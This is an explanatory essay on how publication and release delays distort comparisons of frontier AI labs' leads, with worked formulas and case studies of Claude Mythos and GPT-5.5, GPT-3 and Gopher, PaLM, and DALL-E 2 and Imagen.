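# Publication and Release Delays in Frontier AI, and How to Measure a Lab's Lead

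## What does it mean for one AI lab to be ahead of another?

A frontier AI lab is a company or research group that trains some of the most capable AI models of its day. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the best-known examples. People usually measure a lab's lead in months. One lab is six months ahead of another if the other needs six more months to build a model as good. But outsiders rarely know when a lab built a model. They know when it published a paper, showed a demo or opened a product to customers, and by then the model may be anywhere from weeks to more than a year old. That delay varies between labs and between models, so the order of the public dates may differ from the order in which the labs built their models. The order can also depend on which kind of public date is used, such as the date of the paper or of the product.

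Which lab is ahead can depend on whether you compare publication dates or public release dates, as it did in the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic published a system card (the long document of test results that labs issue with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored so far above the company's previous best that Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access only to a restricted set of partners. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported the company's reason, which was that Mythos was good enough at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through its hacking tests and found it comparable to Mythos. When Willison (2026) linked to the results on 30 April, he pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike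 Mythos, was already available to everyone. Anthropic was therefore ahead by at most 23 days in published results, but OpenAI was ahead in public release because Mythos was still restricted.

### How a lab makes a model, and who can see it happen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, images or audio. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but isn't yet adapted to a particular use. In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples, reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied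 with the results. They then build a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and web access, as with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and deploy it to their own staff, to outsiders, or both.

These stages overlap, so "end of training" is ambiguous. A lab might finish pre-training in January and continue post-training until May. Which date is used matters more than it once did because, according to the same assessment, a growing share of recent gains has come from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. The January model may lack the ability people care about. The sensible date is the day the lab stopped training the version that outsiders later read about or used, and anyone who knows only the pre-training date should say so.

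| Milestone date | What happens | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The lab stops training the version it will describe or ship | Staff, unless the lab discloses the date |
| First internal use | Staff start using the model for the lab's own work | Staff, and sometimes an invited evaluator |
| Announcement or demo | The lab describes the model or shows it working | Everyone, though outsiders cannot check the claims |
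| Paper | The lab publishes a paper, technical report or system card | Everyone |
| Limited access | Chosen partners or testers can use the model | The partners, and the public if the lab tells them |
| General access | Anyone can sign up or pay | Everyone |
| Release of weights | Anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model | Everyone |

Few models have all seven dates, and the order varies. For example, internal use can begin before training ends. A summary of the Mythos system card, titled *Claude Mythos Preview*, dates the first internal deployment of an early version to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos was in wide internal use "during the later stages of its development". A lab can also sell a model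 while access is still limited. Anthropic set its Mythos partners a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes.

A lab may publish a model's weights later than it announces the model or opens hosted access to it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares five releases. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing the model. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came with weights on the day of announcement. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately, on 16 July 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Commey also proposes recording when each kind of user could run a model, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for K3, more than a small hospital has.

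Some models never reach public release. *Models Table*, a public tracker of more than 800 language models, uses one colour for models the public can use, another for those shown only in a video or scripted demo, and a third for those that never left the lab. The third group can only include models that someone outside the lab has heard of.

The date of first internal use is probably the one whose visibility to outsiders has changed most. Between March and June 2026, the evaluation group METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar provision. These summaries need not contain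 a date, however. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. They also warn against treating "internally deployed" as meaning "unreleased", because labs also use many of the models they sell in-house.

### Lags, gaps and leads

The *publication lag* is the time from the end of a model's training to the first paper or announcement that describes it. The *deployment lag* is the time from the end of training to the day outsiders can use the model. It should be labeled limited or general, because a model's limited and general releases can be far apart. For GPT-4, the deployment lag was about half a year. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, cites OpenAI's account of spending six months on safety research,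 risk assessment and iteration before the release. It is unclear how much of the iteration was further training, which would make the lag shorter.

The *release gap* is the time between two labs' public dates for comparable models. People also mostly use public dates to measure how long a model led. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Both leads are counted from public release and exclude any models that labs had only in-house.

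The *capability gap* is the difference, in points, between two models' scores at one moment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on the expert-level tasks in AISI's cyber suite, a gap of 2.8 points. The two models seem comparable on these tasks, because the suite has only 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty, and 2.8 points on one level amount to fewer than three tasks.

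ECI points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by four months on average, and by 8 ECI points. But Epoch likens those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI about eight months.

A *lead* is the time between one lab reaching a stated capability and another lab reaching it. Write T for the date a lab reaches capability c, R for its public date, and d = R − T for its lag. Then T = R − d for each lab, and subtracting lab A's equation from lab B's gives A's lead over B:

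$$T_B - T_A = (R_B - R_A) - (d_B - d_A)$$

The first bracket is the release gap, and the second is the difference in lags. The release gap equals the lead only if both labs waited equally long before releasing.

In a hypothetical case, Lab A reaches a capability on 1 January and releases the model nine months later, on 1 October. Lab B reaches the same capability on 1 April and releases its model two months later, on 1 June. Judged by release dates, B is four months ahead, since R_B − R_A = −4. The difference in lags is 2 − 9 = −7, so A actually leads by −4 − (−7) = 3 months. Using release dates alone therefore picks the wrong leader and gives a lead that is off by seven months.

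Release dates put two labs in the wrong order when the lab that released later had held its model longer than the other, by more than the gap between the releases. A claimed lead can therefore be tested by working out how long the rival would have had to hold its model. GPT-4's one-year lead is hard to overturn, because if OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months, a rival that got there first must have kept an equally good model to itself for about eighteen months. o1's three-month lead is much more fragile, because delays can differ by more than three months. GPT-4 was held for six months, while Mythos was announced six weeks after its first internal use.

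The identity is only subtraction, so any error must come from the dates. R must be the same kind of date for both labs, either an announcement, used with publication lags, or a launch, used with deployment lags. The end of training usually has to stand in for T, although a lab may have reached c earlier, with a half-trained version nobody outside heard about, or later, after writing better software around the model. Errors in the two lags can add up, so if you know each lag to within two months either way, you know the lead to within four.

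In the case of Mythos and GPT-5.5, which lab was ahead depends on when OpenAI's staff first had a model as good at hacking as Mythos. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-5.5 also appears to have been in internal use before its release. The comparison here assumes that the early Mythos of 24 February was already as good at hacking as the one AISI tested, though it may not have been. If OpenAI's staff had an equally good model before that day, OpenAI was ahead all along, but if they first had one in April, Anthropic led by more than a month.

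### Ahead in what?

Any claim that one lab is ahead needs a stated capability c, because the choice of c can change which lab leads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of AI models "jagged" because models do very well on some hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. A lab can be ahead in text and behind in images, or ahead in coding and behind in both. Even within a narrow field such as cyber attacks, different labs can lead on different tests. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos on AISI's expert tasks, but Mythos had been the first model to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 was the second, on a network with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

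Part of one model's apparent lead over another may come from how hard people worked to get results out of each. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that was just as good, provided the prompter supplied more of the structure.

A lab whose models are months behind in skill can still lead on price, which customers treat as a capability. Commey cites AISI's estimates for a 100-million-token attack run in a simulated network: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a seventieth of the Opus price. The estimates use advertised prices and cover the run whether or not the attack succeeds. In the same period, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models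 released four to seven months earlier.

A lab's lead also depends on whether we count all the models it holds or only those it offers to customers. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five out of six. OpenAI used an experimental model it had not released, so it was level with Google on that test if we count models held, but its entry would be left out if we count only models offered. The gap between what labs hold and what they offer could grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 of the researchers interviewed gave a clear view on what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought labs would train a large model, never release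 it, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. Only models offered matter to a customer choosing a supplier today, but models held are the better guide to what comes next if *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is right that internal use lies "upstream" of public products and affects when they appear.

A lab can also lead in research without leading in products. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, in 2017. Six years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 took the top spot on Epoch's index and held it for a year.

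Several groups want to know how far ahead one lab is of another, but they don't all need the same measure. Forecasters draw trend lines through release dates, so their lines run late by however long the labs waited to release. Governments want to know what is coming and from whom. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute has tracked hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests. Investors worry about margins. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, asks whether open models that stay close enough to the closed frontier at a fraction of the cost would turn models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' earnings. The labs need a measure of their lead when they decide whether to hold a model back. Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders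 a head start, and within 23 days the public had a comparable model from OpenAI.

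## How far ahead was OpenAI with GPT-3?

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (weights), ten times as many as any comparable model before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could do many tasks after reading a few examples in its input, without further training. The first lab known to have built a better model was DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google, whose model Gopher has 280 billion parameters.

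OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was 19, 14 or 7 months, depending on which dates you compare. The 14-month figure is the closest to a real lead because it compares when the two labs finished their models, but it is also the only one of the three that relies on a guess.

### The dates

The table gives the dates for GPT-3, Gopher, and three Google systems discussed later. PaLM is a language model with 540 billion parameters, LaMDA is a model Google trained for conversation, and Bard is the chatbot Google first built on LaMDA. A date is "documented" if the lab gave it or the event was public, and "estimated" if an outsider worked it out. An API lets outside programmers send text to a model and get its output back without having a copy of the model.

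| Model | Milestone | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | End of training | October 2019 | Estimated |
| GPT-3 | Paper | May 2020 | Documented |
| GPT-3 | Limited access, through an API | June 2020 | Documented |
| GPT-3 | General access, as the API's waitlist ended | November 2021 | Documented |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Training | November and December 2020 | Documented |
| Gopher | Paper | December 2021 | Documented |
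| LaMDA (Google) | Announcement | May 2021 | Documented |
| LaMDA | Paper | January 2022 | Documented |
| PaLM (Google) | Paper | April 2022 | Documented |
| PaLM | First API access | March 2023 | Documented |
| Bard (Google) | Limited access | March 2023 | Documented |

The only estimate of when OpenAI trained GPT-3 comes from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. His best guess is October 2019. The GPT-3 paper only narrows the date to a window of well over a year. Brown and colleagues trained the model partly on web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, so training can't have begun before 2019, and it must have ended before the paper came out in May 2020. Cottier's 90% confidence intervals for the models' dates in his case studies were one to eight months wide.

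Cottier guesses that GPT-3 had a publication lag of 7 months. Its deployment lag was 8 months for the developers OpenAI gave access to first and 25 months for everyone else.

Gopher's date is much firmer. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) date the model to December 2020 and report 920 hours of training in November and December. That is a little over 38 days, so even if training began on 1 November, it must have ended between about 9 and 31 December. DeepMind collected the web pages and computer code in the training data in November 2020, which fits these dates.

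Sources can disagree even on public dates. The AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical report on the field, states that OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in July 2020, two months after the paper. Many people first noticed the model in July, because developers with API access had begun posting demonstrations on Twitter. Counting from July shortens both the 19-month and 7-month gaps by two months.

### Nineteen months, fourteen or seven

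The 19 months run from OpenAI's paper in May 2020 to DeepMind's in December 2021. This is the release gap, and it answers a question about public knowledge: how long did readers have to wait for a second lab to publish something better? It overstates OpenAI's lead, because DeepMind took 12 months to publish and OpenAI, on Cottier's guess, took only 7. Subtracting the difference in lags gives the lead:

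$$19 - (12 - 7) = 14 \text{ months}$$

GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and Gopher in December 2020, so DeepMind was 14 months behind OpenAI in building a model at least as good as GPT-3. A reader who relied on the papers' publication dates would have overstated OpenAI's lead by five months, or about a third.

Cottier's headline figure is 7 months. It runs from GPT-3's paper in May 2020 to the end of Gopher's training, so it starts from a public date and ends on a private one. That would be a mistake in a measure of lead, but Cottier was studying diffusion, meaning how models and know-how spread from one group to another. For that purpose he wanted to know how soon after the world learned of GPT-3 somebody else had a better model. (GPT-3's publication lag also happens to be 7 months on his estimate. The two sevens have nothing to do with each other.)

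The October 2019 guess affects only one of the three results:

| Measure | GPT-3 finished July 2019 | GPT-3 finished October 2019 | GPT-3 finished January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper to paper | 19 months | 19 months | 19 months |
| End of training to end of training | 17 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| GPT-3's paper to the end of Gopher's training | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |

An error of three months either way would put the lead between 11 and 17 months, still shorter than the 19 months between the papers. For the lead to match that gap, OpenAI would have to have finished GPT-3 in May 2019, five months earlier than Cottier thinks.

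The 7 months are a minimum for OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had GPT-3 by the time it published the paper, so even if it had finished training the model the day before, it would still have been about 7 months ahead of Gopher. This minimum requires no guesswork, but the calculations use whole months, so each could be off by a few weeks.

Both the minimum and the 14-month figure depend on Gopher being the first DeepMind model to reach GPT-3's level. Gopher might have reached that level partway through training, but the run lasted only about 38 days, so this would change the figures by a few weeks at most. An earlier, undisclosed DeepMind model could cause a larger error, but there is no sign of one in the Gopher paper. The next largest model in the family it describes has 7.1 billion parameters, a fortieth of Gopher's size.

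### How much of the wait was just paperwork?

After a lab finishes training a model, its researchers still have to test it, compare it with others and write the paper before they can publish. With GPT-3, they also had to check whether questions from the tests had leaked into the training data. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they analysed how the remaining overlaps affected the results.

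Meta's OPT-175B gives an idea of how long a lab takes to publish a finished model when it has no obvious reason to wait. Meta built the model to roughly match GPT-3 and to share it with researchers. Cottier puts the project at 78 days, from its start to a trained model. According to *opt 175b*, a page of technical notes, training began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented the model in early May. Meta therefore took nearly four months to go from a finished model to a paper, longer than it had spent producing the model.

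The sources give three different lengths for the OPT training run. The start and end dates are 63 calendar days apart, but Susan Zhang, who co-led the work, has said 56 days, and Cottier gives 33. Cottier's figure seems to be pure computing time. The run needed about 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which roughly a thousand chips, each doing 147 trillion operations a second, would finish in 33 or 34 days without interruption. But Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service over two months. This doesn't affect the write-up time, which is counted from the day the run ended, but estimating the end date by adding theoretical computing time to the start date would give a date a month too early.

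Cottier also estimated how long OpenAI and DeepMind deliberately held their papers back. He counted the delay from when each paper would have been ready if the lab had worked on it straight away. For GPT-3, he guessed that testing and writing took three months, which leaves four of the seven months as deliberate delay. For Gopher, he estimated a deliberate delay of nine months out of twelve. He thought both labs were partly trying to put off wide access to a powerful model. If both had published as soon as their papers were ready, GPT-3's would have appeared around January 2020 and Gopher's around March 2021. That 14-month gap equals the lead because his estimates allow three months for testing and writing in both cases.

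The estimate for GPT-3 is fragile. If OpenAI needed four months for the write-up, as Meta did, the deliberate delay falls to three months. If training also ended in January 2020 rather than October 2019, it falls to zero. Toby Shevlane, who interviewed people at OpenAI for his doctoral research, quotes a senior member as saying "We delayed the paper" and that the delay was a matter of months. This is decent evidence of a deliberate delay, though its exact length is unknown.

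The nine-month figure for Gopher is better supported because the end of training is documented. Even if DeepMind had needed six months for the write-up, it would still have waited another six months before publishing. But the paper was an unusually big job, with results on 152 tasks and long analyses of bias and toxic language. It also includes a forecast made in September 2021, so Rae and colleagues were still adding material nine months after training ended. They may have been updating an essentially finished paper, or they may not have finished it yet, in which case some of what Cottier counts as deliberate delay was ordinary work.

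### What the two labs had at the same moment

From December 2020 to December 2021, OpenAI appeared to be ahead based on public evidence, but DeepMind had an unpublished model that beat GPT-3 on many tests. The two labs' papers allow a rough comparison of the models on several of these tests. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the two RACE tests measure reading comprehension at middle-school and high-school level. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge.

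| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% |
| RACE, high school | 46.8% | 71.6% |
| RACE, middle school | 58.1% | 75.1% |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Natural Questions | 29.9% | 28.2% |
| TriviaQA | 71.2% | 57.1% |

Gopher is far ahead of GPT-3 on exams and reading, about level on HellaSwag, LAMBADA and Natural Questions, and well behind on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA comparison may not be fair, because Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 on the Wikipedia questions on the official test server, and DeepMind may have used different questions. Gopher beat the best earlier language model on 100 of the 124 tasks with a published result. Some of those earlier records belonged to newer models than GPT-3, which makes the result more impressive.

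Cottier calls it uncontroversial that Gopher is the better model, and these numbers seem to support that. But the 14-month lead depends on treating "as good as GPT-3" as one overall level. Gopher didn't reach 71% on TriviaQA, so by that measure OpenAI's lead over DeepMind would have been longer than 14 months. DeepMind was the first to reach 60% on MMLU, as far as anyone outside the labs can tell.

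DeepMind also used about 1.6 times as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) as OpenAI, because Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and both labs trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Part of the gap between the two models is therefore due to size.

When labs delay publishing their models, even people who follow the field closely can underestimate what AI can already do. In September 2021, 73 forecasters on a platform called Hypermind predicted the best MMLU score that any AI system would reach by certain dates. On average they expected 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. A straight line between those two points reaches 60.0%, the score of DeepMind's Gopher, around the end of 2022. Rae and colleagues published that score in December 2021, a year earlier, when Gopher was already a year old. The forecasts were therefore about one year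 behind published results and two years behind what labs could do, with the second year due to DeepMind's delay in publishing.

The dates show that DeepMind had passed GPT-3, the model OpenAI's reputation rested on, a full year before anyone outside DeepMind could have known. But this doesn't establish that DeepMind led throughout 2021. The comparison is between DeepMind's private model and OpenAI's public one, and OpenAI had by then had more than a year since finishing GPT-3 to train something better.

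### PaLM and Google's two labs

Gopher was built by DeepMind, which Google owned but which in 2020 ran its own research from London, separately from Google's in-house researchers. The in-house researchers, including a group called Google Brain, built LaMDA and PaLM. The two labs shared hardware, and DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's chips in a Google data centre in Georgia, but they didn't necessarily share models. Gopher's documentation lists DeepMind researchers as its primary intended users and states that DeepMind would not make the model public. Cottier listed Google and DeepMind separately, alongside OpenAI, as the top three developers of language models in 2022. Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

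The length of OpenAI's lead over Google depends on whether DeepMind counts as part of Google. If it does, the lead ended by December 2020 with Gopher. If it doesn't, OpenAI stayed ahead of Google's in-house researchers for longer, though the public dates don't establish how much longer. LaMDA's paper came out 20 months after GPT-3's, and PaLM's came out 23 months after GPT-3's. These are gaps between releases, and calculating the leads would require the dates on which Google finished training the two models.

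PaLM was larger than GPT-3 and performed better. The OPT paper is a useful source for this because Meta, which produced it, had no stake in either model. Zhang and colleagues compared several labs' published results on a common group of language tasks. PaLM generally did better than the other models in every setting, even after allowing for its size, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that Google had used better and more varied training data. Gopher did about as well on these tasks as its size would suggest.

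This comparison is between PaLM and the GPT-3 of the 2020 paper, which wasn't necessarily the model OpenAI was selling in 2022. When Meta's team tested the version of GPT-3 sold through the API, they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published score on one reading test, though they attributed this to a difference in how the two labs ran the test. On a hate-speech test, they wondered whether OpenAI had added safety controls that the original model lacked. OpenAI had also kept training models in the two years since GPT-3's paper. If it held GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, it had the model by about September 2022, five months after PaLM's paper. Google may well have had the best language model in the world in the spring of 2022, but it probably didn't keep that lead for long.

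Throughout 2022, any developer in a supported country could sign up and pay for GPT-3, while PaLM was available only inside Google. Google first gave outside developers access to PaLM in March 2023, 11 months after the PaLM paper and 33 months after outside developers first got access to GPT-3. A business choosing a supplier in 2022 therefore had good reason to regard OpenAI as far ahead, while a researcher comparing published test scores had equally good reason to put Google first. Neither model was available to download. Zhang and colleagues complained in May 2022 that full access to large language models was still mostly limited to a few rich labs.

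Bard made Google look further behind than it was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened limited public access to Bard less than four months later. Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, even though Google had published PaLM, a stronger model, almost a year earlier. People who compared the two chatbots therefore weren't seeing Google's best model.

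## Who was ahead in image generation when DALL-E 2 and Imagen appeared?

In 2022 OpenAI and Google were also competing over text-to-image models. OpenAI had announced its first, DALL-E, in January 2021. In April 2022 it published a much better one, DALL-E 2, and 40 days later Google published Imagen, which scored higher. Most people couldn't use either model that spring, and two smaller companies, Midjourney and Stability AI, opened their own image models to the public before OpenAI or Google did. Which of the four was ahead depends on whether you compare papers, image quality, public access or downloadable weights.

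### The dates

OpenAI gave people access to DALL-E 2 gradually. It began with 200 testers, artists and researchers it had picked (ARTnews, *DALL-E 2 Art Bot Open to All*, 2022). The paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), came out on 13 April 2022. On 18 May OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022), and on 20 July it started inviting a million more. It removed the waitlist on 28 September, five and a half months after the paper (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022).

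Google published the Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), on 23 May 2022. The researchers declined to release the code or a public demo because of possible misuse and offensive material in the training data. Two days later, The Next Web's *Google takes on OpenAI with flashy text-to-image generator* (2022) reported that visitors to Google's website could only build prompts from a short list of phrases. A successor, Imagen 2, reached approved cloud customers in December 2023, according to AI News (2023). Google later built it into its chatbot Bard for users in most countries.

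Midjourney opened its beta to everyone in mid-July 2022, according to *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022). Stability AI, a startup founded in 2020, planned to give approved applicants the weights of its model, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August 2022. Someone leaked the weights a few days early, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew's *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*.

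*DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) includes a timeline that puts the first DALL-E in December 2020, the DALL-E 2 paper in March 2022 and the beta in June 2022. Each date is a month too early. OpenAI's announcement of the beta, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), is dated 20 July, and the post with the timeline also says that users first saw DALL-E 2 in April. Because all three dates are off by the same amount, the cause is probably a formatting error, and they shouldn't count as evidence of earlier private milestones. Using the March date for the paper would lengthen the gap between OpenAI's paper and Google's from about six weeks to between eight and twelve.

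### Four measures, four leaders

| Measure | First | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on the 2022 model | OpenAI (April 2022) | Google (May 2022) |
| Measured quality | Google | OpenAI and Stability AI, about level |
| General access | Midjourney (July 2022) | Stability AI (August 2022), OpenAI (September 2022), Google last |
| Release of weights | Stability AI (August 2022) | None of the others released theirs |

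A different developer comes first on each measure, and slightly different definitions also change the order. OpenAI was first to offer limited access, and its early users had made over 3 million images before Google's Imagen paper came out. The order by publication date depends on whether you count the model or the method. Stability AI built Stable Diffusion on latent diffusion, a technique that Robin Rombach and colleagues had published in December 2021, four months before the DALL-E 2 paper.

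Midjourney has no quality rank because the published comparisons did not include it. The evidence for Stable Diffusion's rank is thin. Casper and colleagues call Stable Diffusion comparable to DALL-E 2, and the two models tied in one small test.

By the time OpenAI removed its waitlist, some users thought the company had lost its lead. Tsai (2022), in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist*, quotes one who thought DALL-E had "missed the boat" because it had no equal at launch but Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had since appeared. OpenAI may have lost some customers by waiting, but DALL-E's usage still grew. OpenAI reported 1.5 million users making 2 million images a day in late September, and its *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) put the figures at more than 3 million people and 4 million images a day on 3 November.

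### How much better was Imagen?

Researchers at the time mostly compared image models by their FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance. To compute it, you run a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. You then compare the averages of the two sets (μ) and the way the numbers vary together within each set (Σ), where r stands for real and g for generated:

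$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets match on these statistics. The first term grows if the generated pictures look different from photographs on average. The second grows if their variety differs from that of the photographs, for example because the model keeps drawing the same few scenes. The formula doesn't use captions, so a model could get an excellent FID with pictures that don't match them.

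Both labs tested their models on captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs that neither had used for training. DALL-E 2 scored 10.39 and Imagen 7.27, where lower is better. GLIDE, an OpenAI model from December 2021, had scored 12.24, so by this measure Imagen improved on DALL-E 2 by more than DALL-E 2 had improved on GLIDE.

I would not lean on those decimals.

The first DALL-E has an FID of about 28 in OpenAI's table and 17.89 in Google's, a difference three times as large as the one between DALL-E 2 and Imagen. FID can also differ from human judgment. When Ramesh and colleagues showed raters pictures from DALL-E 2 and GLIDE side by side, the raters preferred DALL-E 2 in only 48.9% of comparisons for realism and 45.3% for matching the caption, even though it had the better FID. They preferred it in 70.5% of comparisons for variety, which FID rewards.

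Google therefore also asked people to compare image models on DrawBench, a new set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, positions, rare words, misspellings and lettering. For each prompt, raters saw eight pictures from each of two models. They chose which set looked better and which matched the prompt better, or said they were indifferent. Each category had 25 raters. Raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for picture quality in all 11 categories, and clearly preferred it for matching the prompt in 7.

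DrawBench's choice of prompts probably helped Imagen. One category has hard prompts from the first DALL-E paper, another has hard prompts from a Reddit forum about DALL-E 2, and a third has prompts from a critique of DALL-E 2 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and two colleagues. Ramesh and colleagues had also admitted that DALL-E 2 mixed up which colour belonged to which object and garbled written words. DrawBench has a category for each of these faults, and Imagen beat DALL-E 2 by a wide margin in both.

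Google wrote DrawBench, but it published the prompts and used random samples from Imagen instead of picking the best ones, and OpenAI researchers allowed it to use DALL-E 2's pictures. The results are good evidence that Imagen had fixed several known faults in DALL-E 2. They are much weaker evidence about overall quality, because Google decided how many of the 200 prompts tested lettering and how many tested something DALL-E 2 did well. Imagen's better FID score strengthens the case for its overall quality, since OpenAI had chosen that test for its own paper. However, the two tests used different versions of DALL-E 2. OpenAI's FID score is for the research model in its paper, while DrawBench used the public version, which OpenAI had trained for longer and on more data.

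Outsiders couldn't run their own prompts on Imagen, so the best independent check came from a bet. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image model would manage at least three of five awkward prompts, one of them an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. A prompt counted if at least one of ten pictures got every detail right. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that Imagen managed three of the five, Parti (another Google model, announced in June 2022) managed two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion managed none.

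DALL-E 2's score of zero means little, because Alexander had picked prompts that it already failed. He also treated Imagen more leniently. Imagen would not generate people, so he replaced them with robots, and he accepted a doubtful robot farmer after denying DALL-E 2 credit for a near miss on the same prompt. Without the farmer, Imagen would score two. Both Google models also beat Stable Diffusion, and that comparison is fairer because nobody had picked the prompts to defeat it. Alexander needed three months to get someone at Google to run five prompts, so outsiders could not confirm Google's May claims until the autumn.

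Marcus objected to a different claim, the "deep language understanding" in the title of Google's paper. In *Image generation*, he recalls arguing in 2022 that Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well but failed in all four attempts he had seen at a horse riding an astronaut. He reasoned that a model that understood the sentence should manage both, while one that matches words to familiar pictures will manage only the common arrangement. He also distinguished between coaxing a particular picture out of a model and relying on it to interpret any prompt correctly. Saharia and colleagues partly concede the point in Google's paper, since they include the reversed prompt in DrawBench and report that both models struggled with that category.

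Google's best counter-evidence is that enlarging the part of Imagen that processes the prompt improved its pictures more than enlarging the part that generates them. Alexander, too, took his results as a sign that ordinary progress would solve the problem. But when Marcus tried the horse and astronaut prompt again three years later on Imagen 4, it failed all four times. Four attempts is a tiny sample, and none of this puts DALL-E 2 ahead of Imagen. It does mean that Google's lead was in drawing what people usually ask for, which is a narrower capability than understanding language.

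### What 40 days between papers can show

Going by the dates, Google was about six weeks behind OpenAI, assuming both labs took equally long to publish. In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan offered a rule of thumb that by the time a paper is public, the model has probably existed for a month, and often longer.

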